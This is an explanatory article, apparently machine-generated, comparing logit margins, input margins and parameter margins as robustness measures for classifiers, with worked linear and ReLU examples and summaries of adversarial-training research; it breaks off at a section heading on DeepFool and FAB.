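# Logit margins, input margins and parameter margins as measures of classifier robustness

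## What the three margins measure, shown on a linear classifier

The margin of a classifier's decision measures how close that decision is to changing. The logit margin is the gap between the classifier's two highest scores. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input that flips the decision, and the parameter margin is the size of the smallest change to the classifier's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that flips it. Researchers use all three to gauge robustness, meaning how well a classifier keeps its answers right when its inputs or circumstances change. For a linear classifier, the simplest kind, we can calculate each margin by hand and convert it into the others. Both are harder for deep neural networks, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this.

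### Classifiers, boundaries and changes to the input

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It usually computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A further step often converts the logits into probabilities without changing the ranking of the classes.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) write the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs x with fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), where fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i. With two input coordinates, the boundary is a line or curve on a plane. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so the boundary is a surface in 3,072 dimensions and can't be drawn.

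Calling a change "small" requires a norm, which is a way to measure the change's size. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. For example, a change of (0.3, −0.4) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4.

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to make a classifier err. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) shows a photograph that a widely used image network mislabels as a purse after such a perturbation. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this difference need not be deliberate or small.

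### One input and one weight vector

Suppose a linear classifier assigns inputs with two coordinates to class A or class B. It has a weight vector w and computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It predicts A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. The score represents the logit of A minus the logit of B, and the boundary is the line where w·x = 0.

Let w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1). The score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10, so the classifier predicts A.

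The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, which here is simply the size of the score: 10. (With many classes the runner-up varies from input to input, and a signed version compares the true class with its best rival.)

The input margin is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. In the ℓ2 norm, the score falls fastest when x moves directly against w. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so each unit of movement lowers the score by 5. The score reaches zero after a distance of 10/5 = 2, at the point (0.8, −0.6). The classes tie there, and any further step in the same direction changes the prediction. People usually ignore this difference and call the distance to the tie the margin.

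The ℓ∞ input margin is smaller. If each coordinate may move by up to t, moving both by t lowers the score the most, by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the score reaches zero at t = 10/7, about 1.43. Guo and Zhang give the general rule for linear classifiers and for linear approximations of other classifiers, which is to divide the score by the norm of its gradient, using the norm dual to the one that measures the input change. For ℓ2 changes the dual norm is also ℓ2, and for ℓ∞ changes it is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7 here.

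In this example, the parameter margin is the ℓ2 size of the smallest change to w that brings the score of this x to zero, with x held fixed. The expression w·x treats w and x alike, so the same argument applies with their roles exchanged. Moving w directly against x lowers the score by √5 (the length of x) per unit of movement, so the score reaches zero after 10/√5, about 4.47. The new weight vector is (−1, 2), which gives a score of (−1)·2 + 2·1 = 0. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, note the matching fact about the final linear layer of a network: the length of the layer's input limits how fast the layer's output can change as its weights change.

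The figure of 4.47 depends on what counts as a weight. If the classifier stores a separate weight vector for each class, and w is the difference between the two, an adversary can split the change between them. Moving A's vector by (−2, −1) and B's by (2, 1) gives a total ℓ2 change of only √10, about 3.16. If the score is instead w·x + b, with a constant b that starts at zero and may also move, the smallest change is 10/√6, about 4.08. All three figures are correct, so a parameter margin is meaningless unless its author states which weights may move and which norm measures the change.

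### Multiplying the weights by ten

Now replace w with 10w = (30, 40) and leave x alone.

| Quantity | w = (3, 4) | w = (30, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 10 | 100 |
| ℓ2 input margin | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ input margin | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change to w that brings the score to zero | 4.47 | 44.7 |
| The same change as a share of the length of w | 0.894 | 0.894 |

Multiplying w by 10 does not move the boundary, since 10w·x is zero exactly where w·x is zero. Every input keeps its class and its distance from the boundary, but the logit margin grows tenfold. Reading the logit margin as a distance would therefore wrongly suggest that the classifier had become ten times as robust to input changes. The probabilities do change. Under the usual conversion, a score of 10 gives class A a probability of about 0.99995, and a score of 100 gives a probability so close to 1 that ordinary computer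 arithmetic rounds it to 1.

The absolute parameter margin rises tenfold only because the weight vector is now ten times as long, so a change of fixed size has a tenth of the relative effect. Whether this is a real gain depends on the threat. Longer weights do help if errors in a memory chip add noise of a fixed size to each stored weight. They don't help if the noise grows with the weights, as it does when they are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. In that case the relevant figure is the share of 0.894, which is the cosine of the angle between w and x and so doesn't change when either vector is stretched.

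The usual repair is to divide the logit margin by a measure of the size of the weights, which yields a normalised margin. Here 10/5 and 100/50 both give 2, the ℓ2 input margin. Many networks share the linear classifier's indifference to scale. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) uses the standard term: a network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. The power is 1 for the linear classifier. Whatever the power, rescaling all the weights together leaves the boundary of a homogeneous network in place while the logit margin can take any positive value one likes. (In deep networks one can also scale one layer up and another down, which makes trouble for parameter margins in particular.)

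### Why the three agree here

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w gives an input x the score s. The logit margin has size |s|. The ℓ2 input margin is |s|/‖w‖, where ‖·‖ is ℓ2 length, and the parameter margin, meaning the smallest ℓ2 change to w that brings the score to zero, is |s|/‖x‖. The three margins therefore differ by two known factors, the length of the weights and the length of the input.

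Within one linear classifier, the logit margin and the input margin always rank inputs in the same order, because the length of the weights is the same for every input. The parameter margin can rank them differently because it depends on the length of the input, which varies. For example, under the original w = (3, 4), the input (4, 0) is more robust than x = (2, 1) to changes in the input but less robust to changes in the weights. It has the higher score, 12, and the larger input margin, 2.4. But its length is 4, so a change to w of size 3 is enough to bring its score to zero, compared with 4.47 for (2, 1).

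If all inputs have about the same length, that discrepancy goes away and the agreement is as close as it can be. The support vector machine, which made the margin a central idea in machine learning, needs no such condition because its linear form maximises only the input margin. Cortes and Vapnik define the optimal hyperplane as the linear decision function with maximal margin between the training examples of the two classes. Only the few examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine it. Cortes and Vapnik had a reason to want few support vectors, because if the hyperplane separates the training data without error, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of input coordinates doesn't appear in that bound.

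Rescaling w does not change the decisions, so the method fixes the smallest score in the training set at 1. The smallest input margin is then 1/‖w‖, and maximizing it means minimizing ‖w‖. If (2, 1) were the nearest example, the weights (3, 4) would become (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5 and margin 1/0.5 = 2.

Requiring robustness to weight changes gives the same linear classifier as requiring robustness to input changes if all inputs have about the same length. Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) show this in *Theory of Deep Learning III* for training data that a straight boundary can separate. They require every training example to keep its correct class when the weight vector w changes by up to a fraction ρ of its length. The most damaging change points along the example x and lowers its score by ρ‖w‖‖x‖. With inputs of length about 1 this is ρ‖w‖, so each example needs a score of at least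 ρ‖w‖ on the correct side. Moving the example itself by up to ρ also lowers its score by at most ρ‖w‖, so requiring it to keep its class under such moves gives the same inequality. The support vector machine satisfies this inequality with the largest ρ. Without the assumption about input length, the two values of ρ can differ. For the example input (2, 1), whose length is √5, ρ is 0.894 for weight changes and 2 for input changes.

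### What breaks the agreement in deep networks

Support vector machines also have this problem when they draw curved boundaries. A kernel support vector machine maps each input to a new set of features and separates the classes with a flat boundary in that feature space. Akaho (2018), in *Maximing the Margin in the Input Space*, points out that the classifier maximises its margin in feature space but sometimes has a very small margin in the input space, because the two spaces measure distance differently. Deep networks have the same problem because their final linear layer acts on learned features.

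A formula from a proof in *Neural Expansion* (2026) separates the causes. Start at an input and walk in a straight line until the predicted class ties with another. In words, the distance is

(logit gap at the start + remainder) ÷ (rate at which the gap closes at the start).

The remainder is the error in a linear approximation of the logits. For a linear classifier it is zero, and the closing rate in the best direction is ‖w‖ at every input, whereas a deep network has a nonzero remainder and a closing rate that varies with the input.

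Sensitivity differs from input to input. Suppose a network with one hidden unit takes a single input x, and its score is 3x when x is positive and x when x is negative. The boundary is at zero. At x = 2 the logit margin is 6 and the distance to the boundary is 2. At x = −4 the logit margin is 4 and the distance is 4. The input with the larger logit margin is nearer the boundary because the score changes three times as fast on its side. Dividing both logit margins by the size of the weights can't correct the order, since both inputs share the same weights.

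The boundary also curves, so the linear formula can give the wrong distance. If the score is 1 − x₁² − x₂², for example, the boundary is a circle of radius 1. At the point (0.5, 0) the score is 0.75 and the gradient has length 1, so the formula puts the boundary 0.75 away, but the true distance is 0.5. At the centre the gradient is zero, so the formula is undefined, and every point on the circle is equally near. Akaho names this lack of a unique nearest point as one of the obstacles to computing the margin. Guo and Zhang judge an exact expression for the input margin of a deep network "very challenging, if not impossible", and practitioners use approximations and bounds instead.

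Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of real networks' decision boundaries at points near 50 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarially perturbed inputs, made the boundary flatter, and curvature depended far more on the training method than on the network's architecture or accuracy. So the linear picture describes some networks better than others, and one can't tell which from test accuracy.

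The same two problems arise for the weights of a deep network. The last layer receives an internal representation whose norm varies from one input to the next, and the score is not a linear function of all the weights taken together.

### One word for several quantities

Papers often use "margin" for any of these quantities without saying which one they mean. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, calls this confusing and lists three uses: a gap between output scores, a distance in the input space, and a distance in the space of a hidden layer. Longer names can also be ambiguous. Guo and Zhang use "classification margin" for a distance in input space, while Evans and Tanner use it for a difference of logits. *MCEL* (2026), which studies networks that must tolerate errors in their weights, also uses it for the score gap, and proposes that gap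 as a measure of tolerance to weight changes. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* uses "robustness margin" for the smallest input change that flips the decision on any example in a dataset, so it describes the network as a whole rather than a single input.

"Parameter margin" has the least settled meaning of the three terms. Some authors use it for the smallest weight change that flips a decision, while others use "margin in parameter space" for the logit margin divided by the norm of the weights. For w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the smallest weight change is 4.47 and the normalised logit margin is 2, both measured in ℓ2.

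## The logit margin: the gap between the two highest scores

The worked example above had two classes, so one score was enough. With three or more classes, there are two ways to measure the gap between logits, and they give different values whenever the classifier makes a mistake.

### Signed and unsigned margins

The logit margin in the linear example is the unsigned version, the highest logit minus the second highest. It is never negative, and computing it requires only the logits. The signed logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the signed version to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The margin is positive when the model picks the right option and negative when it picks a wrong one. A small positive value means that the model is right but a wrong option's logit is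 almost as high. Computing the signed margin requires the true label, so it is available on a labelled test set but not on new inputs in deployment.

The signed and unsigned margins are equal when the prediction is correct, but they usually differ in more than sign when it is wrong. Suppose the logits are 5, 4 and 1, and the true class has logit 1. The unsigned margin is 1, because a shift of 1 in the gap between the top two logits is enough to change the prediction from one wrong class to another. The signed margin is −4, because correcting the mistake takes a shift of 4 between the true class's logit and the highest one. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, use "logit margin" for the absolute value of the signed margin, which would be 4 here. Without a qualifier, the term normally means the unsigned margin.

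### The margin as a ratio of probabilities

The usual conversion from logits to probabilities is the softmax. It gives class i the probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i. If a is the top class and b the runner-up, dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum:

pₐ / p_b = exp(zₐ − z_b), so log(pₐ / p_b) = zₐ − z_b.

The logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the two highest probabilities. A margin of 2 means that the top class is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the runner-up. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) expresses the same relation by writing each logit as the logarithm of its class's probability plus a constant that all classes share.

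The margin cancels that constant, which is useful because the constant doesn't affect the decision. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared how well several scores separate correct predictions from mistakes. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. Across 16 pairings of a convolutional network with an image dataset, the highest logit alone had an AUROC of 0.804 and the margin had an AUROC of 0.874.

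The most common confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, pₐ. It depends on the top class's lead over every other class, whereas the margin depends only on its lead over the second-highest class. With two classes, each determines the other. With ten classes and a margin of 2, the maximum probability can range from 0.45, if the other nine classes tie for second place, up to 0.88, if eight of them are far behind.

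The logit margin and the maximum probability can rank inputs differently. Suppose there are three classes, and on input P the top class leads one rival by 1 and the other by far more, which gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0. On input Q it leads both rivals by 1.2, which gives about 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The maximum probability is higher for P, but the margin is higher for Q. If the probabilities are trustworthy, the top class is more likely to be right on P, but the scores must move further on Q before another class overtakes it.

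The maximum probability and the margin catch mistakes on ordinary data about equally well. In Kalita and Singh's results, the maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.876 on the convolutional networks, compared with 0.874 for the margin. On transformers, the margin was slightly ahead, at 0.895 compared with 0.891.

The scores respond differently to scale. If we multiply all the logits by ten, the margins of P and Q become 10 and 12, in the same order as before. The maximum probabilities become 0.99995 and 0.99999, so Q now ranks above P. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) identifies scale sensitivity as a problem in several softmax-based scores and proposes two margin-based scores that use the raw logits instead. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted constant, is guaranteed to preserve the ranking by maximum probability only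 when there are two classes. Kalita and Singh write that it leaves this ranking unchanged, but their own AUROC on one dataset moves from 0.950 to 0.951 after temperature scaling, which could not happen if the ranking had stayed the same.

### The flip inequality

Kalita and Singh prove that if a perturbation moves the logits from z to z + Δ and flips the predicted label, then the original margin γ was at most √2 times the ℓ2 length of Δ. To prove this, let a be the class predicted before the perturbation, and b a class that ties with a or beats it afterwards.

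1. Before the perturbation, zₐ − z_b ≥ γ, because no rival was closer to a than the runner-up.
2. Afterwards, zₐ + Δₐ ≤ z_b + Δ_b, which rearranges to zₐ − z_b ≤ Δ_b − Δₐ.
3. Together these give γ ≤ Δ_b − Δₐ ≤ |Δₐ| + |Δ_b|.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |Δₐ| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 · √(Δₐ² + Δ_b²). The last square root is at most the length of Δ, which may have other coordinates as well. Hence γ ≤ √2‖Δ‖₂.

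No constant smaller than √2 would work. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0 have a margin of 2. Adding Δ = (−1, 1, 0) makes the top two classes tie at 4, which reduces the margin by 2. Δ has length √2, so this reduction is exactly √2 times the length of Δ.

The proof uses only the logits before and after the change, so it covers a rotated photograph, random noise, an adversarial perturbation or a change to the network's weights. For weight changes, Li and colleagues use a similar result, that if no logit changes by more than γ/2, the margin changes by at most γ. A long Δ need not change the predicted class. For example, adding 100 to every logit leaves the prediction the same, because only the difference Δ_b − Δₐ matters.

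A large margin therefore protects a decision only when the logits move little. If a perturbation moves the logits by a length of 8, the inequality permits a flip at any margin up to 11.3, so a margin of 10 does not rule one out. If it moves them by 0.5, a margin of 1 is more than enough. The margin does not measure how far the logits will move. Bounding that movement with a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify an input change, gives a certificate in input space.

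Kalita and Singh instead measure how far the logits move. They apply a fixed set of mild perturbations to unlabelled calibration images and record, for each image, √2 times the longest displacement of its logits. They set the margin threshold at a high quantile of these values, say the 95th percentile. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the chance that an image has a margin above this threshold and its predicted class still changes under one of those perturbations is at most about 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside the set, which an adversary would use.

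### Why raw margins can't be compared across models

As in the linear example, multiplying a network's final-layer weights and biases by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any decision. The larger margins don't make decisions harder to flip, because every displacement Δ in the flip inequality also grows tenfold.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that gives every input the same two scores, t and 0, with t positive. It always predicts the first class, so no change to an input can flip its prediction, yet its logit margin, t, can be 0.001 or 1,000. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation. Le and colleagues prove that for a loss to rank classifiers by robust accuracy in every case, it must take a single value on all correct predictions of a given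 class and a fixed higher value on all errors. A loss based on the margin varies with t, so it fails this condition. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy, the standard training loss, ranked in the opposite order to classification error under attack.

Trained networks differ in logit scale by large factors. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, took adversarially trained networks and estimated the ℓ∞ input margin of each test image with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. They counted an image as non-robust if this distance was at most 8/255 of the range of pixel values. For each network, they then found the logit margin below which 95% of the non-robust images lay. This threshold ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across the CIFAR-10 networks, and the networks at both extremes were ResNet-18s. A logit margin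 of 5 is therefore well above the threshold for one of them and well below it for the other. The network with the lower threshold was also more robust, with a robust accuracy of 51% against 37%. Differences in how strongly the networks respond to input changes probably also contribute to the gap in thresholds, but a raw margin can't separate this effect from scale.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* shows that the standard adversarial training loss approaches its lower limit only as the logit margins go to infinity. Training for longer can therefore increase the margins without making any decision more robust. The choice of loss also affects the size of the margins. Kanai and colleagues analysed a simplified problem in which training moves the logits directly, and found that the margins under a one-vs-the-rest loss eventually become twice those under cross-entropy.

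The scale of the logits can distort even a direct measurement of robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) rescales the logits of text classifiers to make their confidence extreme without changing any predicted class. Under standard attacks, the rescaled classifiers appear more robust than the originals. According to the paper, the adversarial examples still exist, but the extreme confidence disrupts the attacks' search for them.

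### What adversarial training does to the logits

Adversarial training shrinks logit margins even though it makes classifiers more robust. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial perturbations, three times each. The standard networks classified 94.5% of test images correctly when the images were clean and 0% under attack, compared with 74.0% and 41.5% for the adversarially trained networks. The standard networks had much larger margins, spread almost symmetrically around a high average. The margins of the adversarially trained networks were concentrated near zero, with a long tail to the right and few values above 5.

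Within an adversarially trained network, however, a large margin was a strong sign that an image would still be classified correctly under attack. The margin had no such predictive value in the standard networks, where the attacks succeeded on every image. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of the dataset. A standard classifier was more confident in its mistakes under attack than in its correct answers on clean images, while a robust classifier was more confident in its correct answers, even under attack, than in its mistakes.

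Multiplying an adversarially trained network's logits by ten enlarges every margin without changing any decision, so Seguin and colleagues' conclusion that small margins are required for robustness overall can't be literally true. Their training curves are also evidence against it. After epoch 100 of 200, the margins of adversarially trained networks on the training images became much like those of standard networks, while the networks stayed robust. On test images, the margins remained small and skewed.

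Adversarial training does more than rescale the logits. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by confidence. On average, 11.8% of images differed in rank by more than half the length of the ranking between a standard and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained ones. They also trained a student network on targets that combined an adversarially trained teacher's logit values with a standard teacher's ordering of the classes. These targets kept the adversarially trained teacher's margins, but the student's robust accuracy was zero.

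Later work broadly confirms the drop in confidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) found that adversarially trained models are significantly less overconfident than standard ones, even on clean data, and that a network's activation functions and pooling layers also strongly influence confidence. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) finds that such models tend to be under-confident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence. Rescaling the logits could correct much of that without affecting robustness.

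Kanai and colleagues measured logit margins on adversarially perturbed training images from CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training produced two groups of margins, one near zero and one well away from it. Under several variants that give more weight to images near the decision boundary, nearly all the margins were close to zero. Most of these variants did better than ordinary adversarial training against projected gradient descent, a common attack, but worse against AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks. A model's average margin is therefore not a consistent indicator of robustness, because smaller margins accompany more robustness when one moves from standard to adversarial training, but less when one moves from adversarial training to these variants.

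### Repairs, and what each leaves uncorrected

The most modest fix is to compare each margin with the distribution of margins from the same model. Li and colleagues note that raw margins vary across models and tasks, so they call a prediction fragile when its margin falls below a chosen percentile (the 10th, 25th or 50th) of the margins on held-out perturbed data, instead of below a fixed number. This works within a model but can't show that one model is more robust than another, because a tenth of the margins fall below the 10th percentile in every model.

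Another fix is to divide the margin by the spread of the logits. *MixedNUTS* applies layer normalisation to the logits, which subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation across classes. Rescaling the logits then leaves the margin unchanged, but the normalisation removes too much information. With two classes, the normalised logits are always 1 and −1, so every input gets a margin of 2. With three, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0) both give a margin of 2.12, although the second is almost a tie.

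Dividing by the size of the weights, as in the normalised margin of the linear example, avoids this, but in a deep network the result depends on how size is measured. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and the score v · max(0, ux). At x = 1 with u = v = 1, the score is 1. Scaling both weights by the same factor multiplies the score by the square of that factor. One divisor that grows at the same rate is u² + v², which equals 2 here and gives a normalised margin of 0.5. Setting u = 10 and v = 0.1 leaves the score unchanged for every input, but the divisor becomes 100.01 and the normalised margin falls to about 0.01. Dividing by the product of the two weights' sizes instead gives a normalised margin of 1 in both cases. Both methods use the same divisor for every input to a given network, so neither changes the ranking of inputs or corrects any errors in it.

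The feature-space margin uses a divisor that depends on the classes involved. The final layer of a network is a linear classifier acting on features h, the representation that the earlier layers produce, and class i has the logit wᵢ·h + bᵢ. The features at which classes i and j tie form a flat boundary, so the distance formula for a linear classifier applies with the weight vector wᵢ − wⱼ. For an input with predicted class i, the feature-space margin in the ℓ2 norm is

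the minimum over all other classes j of (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂.

The runner-up does not always give the minimum. Suppose the features are h = (2, 1), there are no biases, and the three classes have the weight vectors below.

| Class | Weight vector | Logit | Gap to A | Distance of weight vector from A's | Distance from h to the tie with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 8 | – | – | – |
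| B | (3, 0) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (0, 3) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

B is the runner-up and the logit margin is 2. But the nearest boundary is with C, the class with the lowest logit, because the gap to C can close five times as fast per unit of distance as the gap to B. Moving h by a distance of 1, to (1.2, 1.6), brings A and C level at 4.8, with B at 3.6. The two margins can also order inputs differently. The features (1.5, 0) have a smaller logit margin than (2, 1), 1.5 compared with 2, but a larger feature-space margin, 1.2 compared with 1.

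If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the divisor is constant and the two margins rank images identically. Ngnawé and colleagues found that robust networks are close enough to this condition that the division makes little difference. For 26 adversarially trained networks, they measured how closely each margin's ranking of images matched the ranking by estimated input margin. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Replacing the logit margin with the exact feature-space margin changed the correlation by at most 0.04.

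The feature-space margin depends on the scale of the features, so it isn't a reliable way to compare models. If the earlier layers produce features ten times as large and the final weights shrink to a tenth, every logit stays the same while the feature-space margin grows tenfold. The margin also doesn't account for how strongly the earlier layers magnify changes to the input, which can vary between inputs. Suppose that near the input with features (2, 1), a change of size 1 to the input moves the features by at most 0.5, while near the input with features (1.5, 0), it can move them by as much as 3 in the direction of the boundary. To a first approximation, the boundary is then at least 2 away from the first input and only 0.4 away from the second, the reverse of their order by feature-space margin.

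## The input margin: how far an input is from the decision boundary

The input margin is a distance in input space, so it accounts for how strongly a network magnifies changes to its input. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers bound it from above and below. The size of any change that alters the predicted class is an upper bound, and attacks search for such changes. A lower bound comes from proving that no change below a certain size can alter the class.

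### The formal definition

Ngnawé and colleagues define the input margin of x as

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : the predicted class of x + δ differs from that of x }.

The infimum, inf, is the largest number that none of these sizes falls below. It is used instead of a minimum because classes only tie at the nearest boundary point, so there may be no smallest size. Equivalently, d(x) is the supremum of the radii ε for which every input within ε of x has the same predicted class as x.

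Papers differ on two details. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the size of the smallest change that makes the prediction differ from the true label, so an image that the network already gets wrong has a margin of zero. Under the definition above, the same image has a positive margin, which is its distance from some other class. The paper also requires every pixel of the changed image to be between 0 and 1, which can increase the margin but not reduce it. If a one-pixel image has the value 0.9 and its class changes only above 1.1, the margin is 0.2 without the restriction and infinite with it.

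When the input margin is defined using the true label, robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of test inputs whose margin is greater than ε. Scionis and colleagues call the plot of this share against ε the robustness–perturbation curve. It shows the whole distribution of input margins in a test set.

In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) split the problem into pairs of classes. For the predicted class a and each rival j, they take the size of the smallest perturbation δ that makes the logits of a and j equal. The input margin is the smallest of these distances over all rivals. This minimum is correct even if a third class has a higher logit than both a and j at their nearest tie, so that the tie isn't on the decision boundary. The third class must have overtaken a on the way there, so its own tie with a is nearer.

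### How the answer depends on the norm

For an input with n coordinates, the ℓ2 norm of a change is at least its ℓ∞ norm and at most √n times its ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ margin therefore lies between the ℓ2 margin divided by √n and the ℓ2 margin itself. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so √n is about 55. If an image has an ℓ2 margin of 0.5, the usual test size for that norm, its ℓ∞ margin is guaranteed only to be at least 0.009, or 2.3/255. This lower bound is smaller than the usual ℓ∞ test size of 8/255.

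Within that range, two norms can order inputs differently. Suppose two inputs have the same score gap of 1 and the score is linear around each of them, with gradient (1, 0) at the first and (0.6, 0.6) at the second. The second input is safer in ℓ2, with a margin of 1.18 against 1, but the first is safer in ℓ∞, with a margin of 1 against 0.83. Spreading the gradient over many coordinates reduces the ℓ∞ margin because an attacker can change all of them by a given amount without a larger ℓ∞ norm than changing one by that amount.

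The ranking of whole networks also depends on the norm, so an input margin is of little use unless its norm is named. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues attacked, the one that did best in ℓ∞ had been adversarially trained in that norm. It classified 66.7% of images correctly under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, it classified only 7.8% correctly at the usual size of 12. A network trained against ℓ1 changes classified 35.7% correctly in the ℓ∞ test and 51.7% in the ℓ1 test.

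### Exact computation

Most image networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an incoming value z. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear and the distance to a tie is easy to calculate. An exact solver has to account for every on/off pattern under which the nearest tie could occur.

A network with two hidden units, small enough to solve by hand, computes the score 1 − 3·max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). It predicts class A when the score is positive. At the input (−0.2, 0.2), the score is 0.8.

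| Units that are on | Score | Nearest tie | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | none | – |
| Second only | 1 − x₂ | (−0.2, 1) | 0.80 |
| First only | 1 − 3x₁ | (0.33, 0) | 0.57 |
| Both | 1 − 3x₁ − x₂ | (0.22, 0.34) | 0.44 |

The exact margin is 0.44. The nearest boundary point lies in a region where the first unit is on, although that unit is off at the input.

Two ReLU units have four possible on/off patterns, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Better search algorithms help, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

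Exact solvers can be practical because many units can't switch within a small distance of the input, so a solver can fix those in advance and search only over the rest. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) did this with mixed-integer programming, which treats each undecided unit as a yes-or-no variable. They verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST (handwritten digit) classifier, they determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. They found one for 4.38% of images and proved that none existed for the rest. Exact methods can therefore handle large networks when the allowed change is small and few units are undecided, but networks trained only for accuracy usually leave far too many undecided.

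### The first-order estimate

The cheapest estimate needs one gradient per rival class. Let g(x) = zₐ(x) − zⱼ(x) be the gap between the predicted class and a rival. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

To close the gap, the last term must equal −g(x). By Hölder's inequality, |∇g(x)·δ| is at most ‖∇g(x)‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, and some direction always achieves equality, as it did for the linear classifier. The smallest change that closes the linearised gap therefore has size

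g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q,

and the first-order estimate of the input margin is the minimum of this over the rivals. Elsayed and colleagues derive the same formula and train networks to enlarge it.

The formula assumes that the gap keeps closing at its initial rate. In the two-unit network, the gradient at (−0.2, 0.2) is (0, −1), so the estimate is 0.8/1 = 0.8, nearly double the exact distance of 0.44. The gradient does not reflect the first unit, which is off at that point but would close the gap three times as fast once it turned on.

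The estimate can also be too small. Suppose a score of one variable is 5 at x = 2, falls with slope 4 until x = 1, and then falls with slope 1 to zero at x = 0. The estimate is 5/4 = 1.25, but the true distance is 2. *The Missing Margin* (Theunissen, Mouton and Davel, 2023) cites an earlier finding that on real networks the estimate is probably well below the true distance. Since the estimate can be too large or too small, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and no fixed factor can correct it.

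The estimate is even worse when the gradient vanishes. At (−0.2, −0.2) both units of the small network are off, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite, although the boundary is only 0.53 away. Elsayed and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator and clip the loss to keep such cases from destabilising training. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first-order change as a unit for measuring drops in the margin, and leaves out inputs whose gradient is zero.

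One can also create the problem accidentally by applying the formula to probabilities instead of logits. Take the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), whose score is 10 and whose ℓ2 margin is exactly 2. The gap between the two softmax probabilities is very close to 1 and its gradient is almost zero, so dividing the gap by the gradient's norm gives sinh(10)/5, or about 2,203. Softmax leaves the boundary where it was but flattens the function near the input, so the slope there is useless for judging distance.

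### Estimates from above: DeepFool and FAB

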